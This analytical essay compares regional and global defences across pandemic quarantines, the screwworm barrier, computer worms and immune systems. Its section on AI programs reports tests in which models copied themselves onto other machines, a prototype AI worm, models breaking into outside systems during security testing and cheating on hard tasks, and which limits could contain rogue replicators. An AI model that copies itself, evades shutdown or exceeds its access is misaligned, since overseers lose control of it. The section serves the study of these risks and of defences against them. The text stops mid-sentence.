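An almost perfect barrier is possible in some places. During the influenza pandemic of 1918, American Samoa held everyone who arrived by ship for five days before letting them ashore. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008) reports that this quarantine began on 23 November 1918 and appears to have kept the disease out while in force. Influenza reached the territory in 1920 but still caused no recorded deaths among the roughly 8,000 inhabitants. Neighbouring Western Samoa lost 19% to 22% of its population. At that rate, American Samoa would have lost 1,500 to 1,800 people.

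Strict quarantine also delayed the disease elsewhere in the region. Influenza arrived in mainland Australia in January 1919, three months after it reached New Zealand, which had no systematic border control. Tasmania held out until August 1919 and New Caledonia until July 1921. About 2.4 in every 1,000 people died in mainland Australia and 0.8 in Tasmania, compared with 7.4 in New Zealand.

The barriers therefore seem to have saved many lives even though they all eventually failed. McLeod and colleagues could not say why the disease killed fewer people when it arrived late. The virus may have become milder, but poverty, crowding and earlier immunity could also explain some of the difference.

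Less strict quarantines did not work. Fiji and Tahiti released passengers who had no symptoms, and both had severe outbreaks. Alaska was remote and had several weeks' warning. But a health officer at Cape Nome lifted the quarantine on a steamship's passengers early because they seemed well, and the first death followed, according to *Role of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions during 1918–1920 Influenza Pandemic, Alaska, USA*.

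Long voyages made the successful quarantines easier, because an outbreak on board had often ended before the ship reached port, as *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, International Measures* explains. Air travel has removed this advantage. By 2009, commercial airlines served every Pacific island country and territory except Tokelau and the Pitcairn Islands.

### New Zealand and COVID-19

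New Zealand is the best-known modern case. It found its first COVID-19 infection on 28 February 2020 and closed its border to most foreigners three weeks later. The virus was already inside, so the country also needed to bring R below 1. It did so with a 49-day national lockdown and first eliminated the virus in May, as *Pathways and obstacles to social recovery following the elimination of SARS-CoV-2* describes. From 8 June people lived almost without restrictions, while new arrivals spent 14 days in quarantine facilities.

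New Zealand's lockdown probably mattered more than the exact date of its first border measures. *Early intervention is the key to success in COVID-19 control* simulated what would have happened if the country had told arrivals to self-isolate five days earlier, and found very little effect on the size of the first outbreak.

The virus got through the border several times, but local restrictions ended the small outbreaks of August 2020 and February 2021. The more contagious Delta variant arrived in August 2021, and a second national lockdown followed. From September, contact tracing and isolation could no longer contain the infections, according to *The End of the Elimination Strategy* (Blair, de Pasquale and colleagues, 2022). The government stopped trying to eliminate the virus in late 2021.

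The threshold explains why measures that had worked before could fail against a new variant. Measures that prevent 70% of infections reduce an R of 2.5 to 0.75, but an R of 5 only to 1.5. Stricter measures could have made up the difference, but the Royal Commission of Inquiry into COVID-19 (2026) found that people were increasingly tired of restrictions by then.

COVID-19 killed 26 people in New Zealand in 2020 and another 26 in 2021. *Estimating excess mortality during the Covid-19 pandemic in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Plank, Senanayake and Lyon, 2024) compares all deaths with the number expected without a pandemic. In 2020, New Zealand had about 2,300 fewer deaths than expected, partly because measures against COVID-19 also suppressed influenza. In 2022, after the Omicron variant became established, it had about 2,700 more than expected, and in 2023 about 1,200 more.

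After Statistics New Zealand revised its population figures, Plank and colleagues raised their estimate of total deaths over the four years from 0.7% above the expected number to 2.0% above it. That is roughly 600 extra deaths per million people, compared with 1,500 to 4,500 in most of the rich countries in the OECD. The strategy therefore did more than postpone deaths. People received more than 10 million vaccine doses between February 2021 and February 2022, so most had some protection before they were exposed to the virus.

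These measures placed a heavy burden on the country. The border closure lasted 709 days, and Auckland spent more than six months in lockdown. The government's pandemic fund came to 60 billion New Zealand dollars. More than half of it went to things not directly related to the pandemic, according to the health minister's account of the Royal Commission's findings in the New Zealand Government's *Government responds to COVID-19 Inquiry* (2026). In early 2022, about 3,000 people occupied the grounds of Parliament for 23 days, mainly to protest against vaccine mandates.

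The Royal Commission found that the strategy had saved lives but that the government adapted it too slowly to later variants, according to The Straits Times' *New Zealand Covid-19 curbs saved lives but brought social fiscal costs*. The commission also criticised the government for lacking plans for an outbreak it could not contain. The main lesson for other regions that rely on a delay seems to be that they should decide in advance what they will do when the barrier fails.

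### How much geography explains

Being an island helps a region hold out. Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, compared 193 countries in 2020 and 2021. Islands averaged 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people, and other countries averaged 194. Small islands often have only one port or airport to guard, while a country with long land borders may have hundreds of crossings.

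But geography alone did not decide the outcome. Western Samoa was as much an island as American Samoa in 1918. New Zealand was as remote in 1918, when it had no systematic border control, as it was in 2020. Some successful regions also had land borders. China was one of the five countries that Boyd and colleagues classed as clearly pursuing elimination, and these five had slightly fewer deaths than expected in 2020 and 2021. Canada's Atlantic provinces also went for long periods without local cases.

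Among islands that closed their borders completely, those that stayed closed longer had fewer excess deaths (a correlation of −0.62). Among other countries there was almost no link. This is fairly weak evidence that long closures caused the low death rates, because a country without the virus has more reason to stay closed. When Boyd and colleagues controlled for corruption in the 19 islands with data, the effect of closure was no longer statistically significant. Well-governed islands may have done better partly because they did many things well. Iceland and Barbados had fewer deaths than expected without ever closing completely.

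The comparison also stops at the end of 2021, before several of the most protected countries had reopened, so it shows that they held out for two years but not what happened afterwards. Boyd and colleagues found no consistent relationship between border measures and economic growth, so keeping the virus out may have cost less overall than New Zealand's spending suggests.

Judging from these cases, I think geography can make a good barrier practical, but people still have to build it and control the outbreaks that get through.

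### A permanent barrier against the screwworm

The quarantines of 1918 and 2020 had to last only a few years, but a region may have to hold out indefinitely against a threat that remains common nearby. North America has tried to do this against the New World screwworm, a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals. Its maggots eat living flesh and can kill an untreated cow.

The United States eradicated the fly from its territory in the 1960s by breeding enormous numbers of flies, sterilising them with radiation and releasing them. A female usually mates only once, so if her mate is sterile she leaves no offspring. The released flies cannot multiply, and Freitas wanted the same to be true of defensive nanomachines.

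Releasing sterile male flies shrinks a wild population only if they sufficiently outnumber the wild males. Suppose that, without intervention, each generation of wild flies would be five times as large as the last, and that defenders release nine million sterile males per generation. If there are one million wild males, one female in ten finds a fertile mate and the wild population halves. The next release then works better because there are fewer wild males. If there are three million wild males, one female in four finds a fertile mate and the population grows.

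| Generation | Wild males, starting from 1 million | Wild males, starting from 3 million |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 1 | 500,000 | 3,750,000 |
| 2 | 132,000 | 5,500,000 |
| 3 | 9,500 | 10,500,000 |
| 4 | 50 | 28,200,000 |

The tipping point in this example is 2.25 million wild males. The same supply of sterile flies that wipes out a population below that number cannot stop one above it. Spreading the supply over a larger area can also make it fail, because each place gets fewer sterile flies.

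After the American eradication, screwworm flies kept crossing from Mexico, and in 1972 there were tens of thousands of cases in the southern United States. The two countries then worked to push the fly south, and Central American governments later joined them. By 2006 they had eliminated it as far south as the Darién, a forested region in eastern Panama. Panama's border with Colombia there is about a tenth as long as the border between the United States and Mexico, so it is much cheaper to cover with sterile flies. A plant in Panama bred these flies for release as a barrier against the screwworm, which remained common in South America.

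The barrier held until the early 2020s. In 2023 Panama had more than 6,500 cases, up from about 25 in a typical year. The fly then spread through Central America and reached southern Mexico in late 2024. The reasons are not fully clear, but people probably helped it spread by trucking infested cattle much farther than a fly can travel on its own. The countries behind the barrier had relied on it for years and had few other defences ready.

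In June 2026 the first American case of this outbreak appeared in a calf in South Texas. The US Department of Agriculture released millions of sterile flies and reported only four new infestations in August and three in September. An entomologist quoted in Texas Public Radio's *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (2026) attributed the low numbers to a summer that was too hot and dry for the flies. The total then rose from 79 infested animals on 1 November to 130 on 12 November, according to KEDT's *New World screwworm cases rise to 130* (2026). By 29 November there had been more than 90 new infestations that month, and the fly had spread across Texas, New Mexico and Arizona towards California.

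Only two of the first 130 infested animals were wild. Ranchers and pet owners examine their animals much more often than anyone examines a wild deer or elk, so there may be many more cases in wildlife.

The plants in Panama and Mexico together produce about 200 million sterile flies a week, which is too few for the area the outbreak now covers. When the Department of Agriculture moved some of its releases from Texas to Arizona and New Mexico, more cases appeared in South Texas. A new plant in Texas, estimated to cost $600 million, should open in April 2027. A regional director of the Texas Animal Health Commission told Texas Public Radio that supply might be adequate by late 2027 if everything goes to plan.

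About 170 infested animals is still a tiny number in a country with more than 80 million cattle, and the United States may well eliminate the fly again. The barrier gave the countries behind it many years with almost no screwworm, so it was probably well worth having. But the barrier also shows how a regional defence can fail after working for a long time. While the fly survived in South America, the barrier had to hold every year. Once it failed, the fly could spread through several countries faster than anyone could produce enough sterile flies to stop it. Larger reserves north of the barrier might have prevented this. Eradicating the fly in South America might have too, but that would have been a far bigger project.

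### Island refuges and sealed habitats

If a threat were bad enough, the aim might shrink from protecting a region to ensuring that somebody survives. A good refuge must be able to close its borders, support itself for a long time and keep enough skilled people to help rebuild afterwards. In 2020 Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, who both worked on the 193-country comparison, ranked island nations that could serve as refuges from an extreme pandemic. Australia came first, followed by New Zealand and Iceland. Together, these three countries have about 0.4% of the world's population.

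Islands are much less promising against replicators that drift on the wind, for which a refuge would have to be airtight. In March 2000 Billy Brown, a contributor to the Extropians list, set out how the survivors of a nanotechnological attack would depend on how hard it is to defend a human body:

| Difficulty of defending people | Who could survive |
|---|---|
| Impossible, and no hardware can be defended either | Practically nobody |
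| Impossible, but hardware can be defended | Perhaps people in isolated bunkers with many layers of protection |
| Very difficult | People with pressure suits, airtight habitats and careful decontamination |
| Easy | Anyone who can afford a defence, including most people in modern countries |
| Trivial | Everybody, because the whole world can be immunised |

Brown favoured the middle row. He thought a sealed habitat could keep out nearly all the hostile machines, and that an artificial immune system in each person could destroy the few that got in. This fits Freitas's estimate that a body would have far more time to deal with a milligram of attackers than with 42 grams. But Brown gave no calculations, and he limited his list to the early years of nanotechnology, before people could redesign their bodies.

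The fourth row may be the most relevant to the dispute about global coverage. Brown thought that if defence were easy but cost money, most modern countries would survive, while poor countries and the natural biosphere "could easily be destroyed". Local defences would protect their owners, but billions of other people might still die. The survivors would have to grow food without the soil, insects and forests they had depended on, as they might after a release of mirror bacteria.

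Refuges could be very valuable even though they would not help anyone outside, because preventing extinction would allow future generations to exist. But they are a poor substitute for a defence that protects the people alive now.

A refuge must also last as long as the threat does. If a sealed habitat has a 1% chance of a fatal breach each year, its chance of lasting a century is about 37%. With ten such habitats, the chance that at least one lasts is 99% if the breaches are independent. On average, about six of the ten would still fail. Independence is a reasonable assumption for accidental leaks, but not for attackers who search for survivors.

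## Computer worms and self-copying AI programs

An island can keep a disease out because travellers take hours or weeks to arrive and officials can stop them at the port. Computer networks offer much less of this protection. A worm can reach a machine on another continent almost as fast as one in the next room, and if the number of infected machines doubles every 8.5 seconds, a barrier that stops 99% of arrivals delays the spread by less than a minute.

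### Slammer

The Slammer worm began to spread on 25 January 2003 among machines running Microsoft's database software. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to *Vigilante* (Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2005), a paper that proposes a defence against such worms. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) report in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. They counted about 75,000 infected machines, though the true total was probably higher. Of those counted, 43% were in the United States, 12% in South Korea and 6% in China.

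If the number of infected machines doubles every 8.5 seconds, one becomes 75,000 in less than two and a half minutes. Slammer took somewhat longer because its copies soon used so much of the network's capacity that they slowed each other down.

Microsoft had released a patch about six months before the Slammer outbreak, but many owners had not installed it. Within an hour of the outbreak, many network operators were blocking the worm's traffic, which was unusually easy because it used a port that carried little else. But by then the worm had infected almost every machine it could, so the blocking relieved congestion without preventing many infections.

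Slammer disrupted cash machines, airline flights and an emergency call centre, even though it contained no instructions to steal or destroy anything. The disruption happened mostly because a few infected machines could use up a site's whole connection and cut off every other computer there. Patching a machine therefore did not fully protect it from an unpatched neighbour.

Running rare software gives little protection against a worm this fast. Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimated that a similar worm could infect a population of only 20,000 machines in under an hour.

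### Simulating a quarantine of the internet

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) used simulations to test whether defences inside the network could contain a worm. They based their worm on Code Red, which had infected almost 360,000 web servers in fourteen hours in July 2001. Each infected machine tried ten random internet addresses per second. There are about 4.3 billion addresses, so roughly one attempt in 12,000 reached a vulnerable machine, and a new copy needed about 20 minutes to find its first victim.

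One simulation study compared two methods of containment. With address blacklisting, members of the defence ignore all traffic from machines known to be infected. With content filtering, they ignore any traffic that matches a description of the worm. At first the simulation assumed that every machine took part and received each warning at the same moment. A defence succeeded if, in 95% of runs, the worm infected no more than 1% of the vulnerable machines within 24 hours.

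Blacklisting worked if it reacted within 20 minutes, because a copy needs that long to find a victim. If the defence cuts off each infected machine after ten minutes, the average number of machines it infects (R) is 0.5. If the defence takes 30 minutes, R starts at 1.5 and the worm spreads.

Content filtering could take up to two hours, because a description of the first copy blocks all the others. But if every copy were different, each would need its own description, and filtering would do no better than blacklisting.

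Faster worms leave defences much less time to react. To keep infections to 10% against a worm that made 100 attempts per second, blacklisting had to react within 3 minutes and filtering within 18 minutes. At 1,000 attempts per second, filtering had to react within 2 minutes. With the infection rate that Costa and colleagues used for Slammer, blacklisting would have to cut off each infected machine in less than 9 seconds.

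### When only some networks take part

Moore and colleagues then dropped the assumption that everyone took part. They located about 339,000 of the machines that Code Red had infected and worked out the route between each pair. The table shows how many of these routes different groups of networks could filter. A customer network filters only its own traffic, whereas the largest networks, mostly internet providers, also filter what they carry for others.

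| Networks that filter | Routes between vulnerable machines that they cover |
|---|---:|
| 25% of customer networks | 34.0% |
| 50% of customer networks | 56.6% |
| 75% of customer networks | 74.6% |
| The 10 largest networks | 88.3% |
| The 20 largest | 95.0% |
| The 40 largest | 98.2% |
| The 100 largest | 98.9% |

With a reaction time of two hours, the simulated Code Red worm still infected more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines when 75% of customer networks filtered it. When the 20 largest networks filtered it instead, it infected only a minority, and when the 40 largest did, it infected less than 5%. There were more than 11,500 networks in total, so filtering by about one in 300 could have protected nearly all the vulnerable machines from a worm of this speed.

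Filtering by the 100 largest networks did not contain faster worms. A worm that made 100 infection attempts per second still infected at least 18% of vulnerable machines within a day, even if the defence reacted in under a second.

The small share of open routes was enough because infected computers do not recover by themselves. If filters close 99% of the routes of a worm that doubles every 80 seconds, it still doubles about every 2.2 hours and can grow more than a thousandfold in a day. A person with measles is infectious for only about a week, so blocking enough contacts brings R below 1. In the worm example, an infected computer infects another about every 3.2 hours until somebody cleans it, so owners would have to clean their machines within that time, on average, to stop the spread. After Code Red, owners took sixteen days to fix the flaw on most machines.

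Filtering can therefore slow an outbreak so that it takes a day instead of minutes, but the delay helps only if people can clean and patch machines much faster than they did in 2001.

### A few detectors that warn everyone

Vigilante, the system that Costa and colleagues designed, seems to need much less participation. A small number of machines act as detectors, running software that watches for attempts to take it over. When an attempt occurs, they send all other members an alert containing what is needed to reproduce the attack. Each member replays the attack inside a sealed-off copy of its own software. If the attack works, the machine writes a filter that blocks it. If not, it ignores the alert.

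Members therefore do not have to trust each other, and an attacker who sends false alerts only wastes a little of their time. This also deals with false alarms. Costa and colleagues thought nobody would adopt an automatic defence that often blocked legitimate traffic. In their tests with Slammer, generating an alert, checking it and creating the filter each took a few hundredths of a second.

In a simulation of Slammer, 75,000 of 500,000 machines ran the vulnerable software. With 75 of these (0.1%) acting as detectors, the worm infected less than 5% of the rest, even when infected machines flooded the system with fake alerts. A rough calculation shows why 75 detectors were enough. Slammer picked its targets at random, so on average it would reach about 1,000 vulnerable machines, or 1.3% of them, before it hit a detector. The alert then needed about 2.5 seconds to reach almost all the others,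 during which a worm with Slammer's doubling time grows by only about a quarter.

The two sets of simulations have compatible results on partial deployment because they leave different parts of the defence incomplete. In the quarantine simulations, information about the worm reached every participating network, but some routes had no filter. In the Vigilante simulations, very few machines could detect the worm, but protection was almost complete because every vulnerable machine could receive an alert, check it and protect itself. The smallpox campaign, by contrast, had searchers nearly everywhere but intense protection only around cases. Sparse sensing was enough against Slammer because the worm sent so many probes that it would soon hit any detector, and because an alert travels faster than a vaccination team.

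Vigilante would probably still protect its users if only half of all computer owners installed it, even though the worm could infect everyone else. Like a vaccine, its filter works inside each machine, so it blocks the attack whatever route it takes, and it keeps working after blocking thousands of attacks. A worm can sometimes reach a machine by a route that avoids a network filter.

The good results depended on other favourable assumptions. The alerts travelled through 1,000 relay machines that the worm could not infect, a trusted authority issued the certificates that members needed to join, and the worm started from only ten machines. The defence worked less well if the attack began on 10,000 machines at once, if the worm spread eight times as fast as Slammer, or if checking an alert took a full second. Costa and colleagues tried the complete process on a chain of only five real machines.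 A quiet worm that attacked a few chosen targets might also never reach a detector.

### How real worms have ended

One person can sometimes do a lot to stop a worm. WannaCry, which spread in May 2017, locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment. Each copy first tried to contact a certain web address, and stopped if it got an answer. The British security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered that address, and the worm soon stopped spreading in most places without governments having to agree or computer owners having to do anything.

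But this worked only because the worm's makers had included an off switch, and other people soon released versions without one. NotPetya, which followed in June 2017, spread around the world from a single compromised software update in Ukraine. It crippled the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, and caused about ten billion dollars in damage, according to Torchbearer Community's *Robust to what?* A company could suffer even if its only link to Ukraine was through a supplier or a branch.

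Conficker appeared in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft had patched the flaw it used, and infected millions of machines. A coalition of companies, researchers and internet authorities blocked the web addresses through which its makers could have sent it orders. This required cooperation from the bodies that manage addresses in more than a hundred countries. The effort largely succeeded, but it did not remove the worm from infected machines. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten estimated in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later. They compared countries and found that national centres set up to help owners clean their machines had made no visible difference.

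So the world contained Conficker without eradicating it. In *Santa Fe city government computers knocked out by worm*, a discussion on an operators' mailing list, a network operator wrote that administrators had completely eradicated the Morris worm of 1988, but that Code Red, Nimda and Slammer had also stayed around. The operator thought that internet providers had come to treat worms as a capacity-planning problem, since they generally could not fix their customers' computers. The internet kept working with many infected machines on it every day.

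An old worm that survives on neglected machines is bad for those machines but mostly a nuisance overall, because patched machines are immune to it. The neglected machines would be more dangerous if a new worm could use them as a large starting population, as in the Vigilante simulation that began with 10,000 infected machines.

### Worms that remove other worms

A defence could reach neglected machines without their owners' help by copying itself onto them. Somebody tried this in August 2003 with a worm called Nachi or Welchia. It removed an earlier worm, Blaster, and installed Microsoft's patch. Its maker had programmed it to delete itself the following year.

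Nachi displaced Blaster on some machines, but its search for more machines to infect produced so much traffic that it disrupted large networks, including the intranet of the US Navy and Marine Corps. Its maker had no permission to change anyone's computer and could not have tested it on all the systems it would reach. Like the live polio vaccine, it could reach people who had not taken the defence themselves, but it had no equivalent of the doctors who watch for the vaccine's side effects.

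Some people now suggest using self-copying AI agents to hunt hostile ones. These agents would also have to compete for resources on other people's machines with programs that do nothing but copy themselves, whereas the body feeds its own immune cells. Security firms could give approved agents servers to run on and signed certificates that expire after a fixed time, but then there would be little reason to let them copy themselves.

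### Worms in software libraries

Most software includes free packages that programmers download from public libraries. In September 2025 a worm named Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main library for the JavaScript language, and infected more than 500 packages. In late November a second version infected about 800 and exposed stolen passwords and keys in more than 25,000 public code repositories.

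These worms could spread from one developer's packages to those of others around the world, but all the packages passed through one library, npm. GitHub, which runs npm, removed the infected packages and blocked uploads containing known traces of the worm. It then tightened its publishing rules. Developers who had already downloaded an infected package had to clean their own machines and replace their passwords.

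A central library makes worldwide protection much easier, because one company can block a worm's route to everybody in a few hours. But it also lets one infected package reach a huge number of users just as quickly. The second outbreak came about ten weeks after the first, so removing copies without quickly changing the conditions that let them spread gave only temporary relief.

### How well AI programs can copy themselves

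Earlier worms carried fixed instructions, so each could exploit only the flaws its makers had planned for. An AI program might work out what to do on an unfamiliar machine. In 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced a threat model called "rogue replication". As Air and colleagues describe it, autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown form a distinct class of threat.

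Such an agent would need the ability to copy itself and some tendency to do so, either because a person told it to or because of how it pursued another goal. Air and colleagues' break-in tests measured only ability. The table shows how often models from two leading companies succeeded, excluding runs in which they refused.

| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
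| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

Both companies have since released stronger models, so current rates are probably higher. The models in these tests installed Qwen, whose weights anyone can download, rather than themselves, because their own weights stay on their developers' servers. To copy itself, a closed model would first have to steal its own weights, and its developer can guard against that without anyone else's cooperation.

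Copying was sometimes harder than breaking in. The largest Qwen model took full control of the target in 64% of runs but produced a working copy in only 19%, mostly because the second agent it started often failed to find the model's files. The prototype AI worm described in Import AI (2026) had the most trouble exploiting flaws. It found a flaw about 80% of the time, exploited it in 53% of those cases, and then copied itself in 88% of the successful attacks, with the help of prepared tools. Its overall success rate was therefore about 37%, so a copy would need about three similar targets to reach an R of 1.

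The household devices that Zhou and Freeman describe are harder for an AI program to run on. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that the researchers ran a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes, because no single box had enough memory. The boxes cost $55 each, or $825 in total. The model worked, but slowly. In a separate test, a worm based on the larger GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines of a simulated network in four of five trials. Small models did better when earlier copies left them notes. First-generation copies managed to set up the model 45% of the time, compared with 84% for the best later generation.

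The software executive Gregory Kurtzer objected that the researchers' own software had launched the programs, the programs had been told to spread, and the target machines required no password. "The experiment was engineered to succeed", he wrote. This is a good objection to the claim that the experiment showed a small model spreading unaided, but a weaker one to the forecast, because badly protected devices are common. In 2016, ordinary malware called Mirai infected hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers that still had factory passwords. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

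Copies might also evolve. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, found that small language models can copy themselves with mutations, improve through selection and adapt to narrow niches. But selection also lowered their mutation rates, and a language model, unlike any organism, can lower its rate to zero. A program that copies itself perfectly would stop evolving, although it might still learn from notes. A large model could instead reproduce by training its offspring, but this would cost much more than copying existing weights, and Hintze judged it technically and economically infeasible for now.

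### Real incidents up to late 2026

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public case of an AI model spreading working copies of itself outside a test. In May, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly said that as far as he knew, nobody had done it in the wild with a locally run language model, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He compared many of the test environments to soft jelly and expected even a moderately monitored company network to be much harder.

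AI models have carried out some of the steps of self-replication on real systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 and an internal research model gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models broke into these systems but did not replicate, though the incident weakens the argument that such abilities work only against poorly defended targets in a laboratory.

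A participant in the online discussion *Personality self-replicators* hoped that some early replicators might be clumsy enough to serve as a warning. Such a warning would help only if people acted on it, and Air and colleagues note that Anthropic has dropped autonomous replication from the list of abilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI no longer makes releases depend on it.

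### Which limits work locally

The need for computing power is the strongest local limit on large models. The biggest ones run only in data centres, where the owner can watch them and switch them off, including any unauthorised copy that a model starts inside its own developer's data centre. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses why a model might start such a copy. Training rewards models for solving problems aggressively, and METR found that they routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. The developer can search its own machines without anyone's permission, but it needs to know what to look for.

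A company can also protect its own network by watching for large transfers. O'Reilly pointed out that sending 100 gigabytes to every newly hacked machine would be very noticeable. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought that something as powerful as Mythos would need too many resources to self-replicate at present. This protection will probably weaken as smaller models become more capable.

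A program that rents its computers is limited by how much money it can earn or steal to pay for them. Closing a program's accounts would not stop it if it ran on stolen machines, because it would not be paying for them.

Hosting firms can shut down any copy they find, but only on their own machines. The chain of copies that travelled from Canada to India used three hosting firms, and all three would have had to act to remove every copy. One firm that ignores complaints can keep a program running, much as a few unvaccinated districts keep polio circulating, so removing the last copy requires everyone's cooperation. But that firm has limited computing power. To keep a large model from multiplying, it may be enough for the firms that own most of the powerful chips to cooperate, just as 40 networks were enough against Code Red.

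No single owner can see all the small models running on household devices, so the main defenders would be device makers and internet providers. *Internet Quarantines* (Schneier on Security, 2010) recounts a proposal made that year by Scott Charney of Microsoft that providers disconnect infected computers, clean them and then let them back online. Providers would have had nine seconds to do this against the Slammer worm. If an AI program doubles every three days, each infected device needs a little over four days to infect another, so a provider could hold R at about 0.5 among its own customers by disconnecting infected devices within two days, which people could do by hand.

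If other providers did nothing, the program could spread from 15 TV boxes to a million devices on their networks in about 48 days. Attacks from those devices might then overwhelm the careful provider's staff, like the outbreak teams in the two-region model. Makers could reduce this risk everywhere by selling devices that are secure from the start, and a large market could require this of any maker that sells there. Neither measure would help with the insecure devices that people already own.

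### The case for a national digital immune system

Nouri argued in *To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) that the United States should build a "digital immune system". American policy relied mainly on keeping advanced chips from rivals and on asking AI companies to make their models refuse dangerous requests. Nouri thought neither could keep up, because China was building its own chips and connecting many weaker ones to make up for their lower quality, and because people could download capable open models that no company controlled.

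The proposed defence would use AI systems to learn what normal activity looks like in a power grid, a bank or a DNA laboratory, flag anything unusual and act before people noticed it. Banks already use simpler versions against fraud. Nouri wanted the government to fund research, set standards, test products and help small utilities, schools and local governments install them. DARPA had already shown in a competition that AI systems could find and repair software flaws automatically.

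This plan has advantages over a worldwide one. A single government could start it without waiting for a treaty, and most of the benefit would go to the people who pay for it. Helping small organisations is also sensible, since Conficker's record suggests that advice and clean-up services do little for machines that nobody maintains.

False alarms are a serious problem for systems that look for unusual behaviour. Suppose a system examines ten million events a day, ten of which are attacks, and wrongly flags one harmless event in 10,000. It raises about 1,000 false alarms a day, or 100 for every attack. If it acts on all of them automatically, it may do more damage than the attackers. Vigilante avoided this by replaying each attack before blocking it, but there is no equally safe way to replay a suspected attack on a power grid. Nouri's systems would also sit deep inside critical infrastructure,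 where faults in them could do serious damage. In 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed around 8.5 million Windows machines. Nouri recognised part of this danger and asked for strict testing and protection against tampering.

The other limit of a national defence is that it doesn't protect machines abroad. If every vulnerable American machine had been immune to Slammer, the 57% of infections that were in other countries could still have happened. With fewer targets, infections would have doubled about every 15 seconds instead of every 8.5, and the worm would have covered the rest of the world a few minutes later. An American bank that relied on a supplier in Seoul might still have lost service.

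A national system could help other countries more by sharing what it detects. An alert that others can check for themselves takes almost no resources to send and does not require them to trust the sender or give it any control over their machines. They would still need software that can use the alert within seconds against a worm like Slammer, or within days against a slow AI program.

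## What biological immune systems show

Nouri's digital immune system and Bray's planetary one both take their names from biology, and Drexler treated the success of white blood cells as evidence that active shields could work. A vertebrate's defences reach almost every part of its body, which seems to favour global coverage, though they are much weaker in some tissues than in others and have no central control. Many animals also live for years with infections they never clear.

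### How a body divides the work

*Principles of Security* (Stacey and Bar-Yam, 2013) describes three layers of defence. The first consists of barriers, such as the skin and the membranes between parts of the body. The second, innate immunity, responds to general signs of damage or invasion wherever something breaks through, for example with clotting and inflammation. The third, adaptive immunity, recognises particular invaders, including ones the body has never met.

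Adaptive immunity depends on a huge variety of cells that exist before any infection. Each T cell and B cell carries a receptor that fits only a few molecular shapes, and only about one T cell in a million fits a given invader. Dendritic cells carry fragments of the invader to the nearest lymph node, a small organ that drains fluid from the tissue around it, where T cells can meet them. If a T cell there fits a fragment, it multiplies and helps matching B cells to multiply. Many of the new T cells travel through the blood to the infected tissue and kill infected cells. The B cells produce cells that release antibodies, proteins that stick to the invader, and the blood carries the antibodies throughout the body.

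T and B cells keep moving even when there is no infection. They spend about a day in a lymph node and then circulate for roughly 30 minutes before entering another, according to estimates in *Modeling lymphocyte homing and encounters in lymph nodes*. Antigens from the tissue near each node therefore meet a changing sample of the whole body's T and B cells.

Finding an invader and clearing it require different kinds of search. In *Distributed Adaptive Search in T Cells*, Moses, Cannon and colleagues (2019) point out that T cells in a lymph node need to find only enough fragments to start a response, and speed matters most because the invader is multiplying. In a lung infected with influenza, T cells have to find nearly all of the virus. Moses and colleagues compare this with ants looking for scattered seeds, which in their models took much longer to find the last 10% than the first 90%.

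Stacey and Bar-Yam write that the immune system has "no single central focus of control". Its cells release signalling molecules that change how nearby cells behave. In *Challenges in cybersecurity*, Schrom, Kinzig and colleagues describe how T cells multiply when they detect a threat, while competing with regulatory cells for a growth signal. The outcome determines whether a full response follows, somewhat like a vote.

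The immune system therefore has no central controller for an invader to capture, but parasites can fake or absorb the signals. Responses that make sense locally can also do serious harm when combined. If bacteria infect too many places at once, signals from all the infected sites accumulate in the blood and can cause fatal septic shock.

In the terms used earlier for global defences, a body's immune system has sensing almost everywhere, a response that can reach almost anywhere, and one design, but no central authority. This is good evidence that wide coverage does not require a central authority. It is weaker evidence that independent countries could achieve wide coverage without one, because a body's cells all inherit the same rules for responding to each other. Countries would first have to agree on such rules.

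### Why larger bodies have more and larger lymph nodes

A horse weighs about 25,000 times as much as a mouse, but a mosquito injects roughly the same number of West Nile virus particles into either. The horse's immune system has far more tissue to search and needs about 25,000 times as much antibody to reach the same concentration in the blood. If the horse started with the same number of matching B cells as a mouse, those cells would have to double nearly 15 more times.

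But larger animals don't seem to respond more slowly. *Scale Invariance of Immune System Response Rates and Times* (Banerjee and Moses, 2010) used data from 25 species infected with West Nile virus, from a 20-gram finch to a 390-kilogram horse. The virus peaked two to four days after infection in all of them, and the timing had no significant relationship to body mass.

Banerjee and Moses explained this with a model of how bodies arrange their lymph nodes. Small nodes close together detect an invader quickly, because dendritic cells have a short way to carry their samples. But each small node contains few matching B cells, so it has to recruit many more from other nodes. Large nodes have more cells on hand and admit new ones faster, but each drains a larger region. The total response time is

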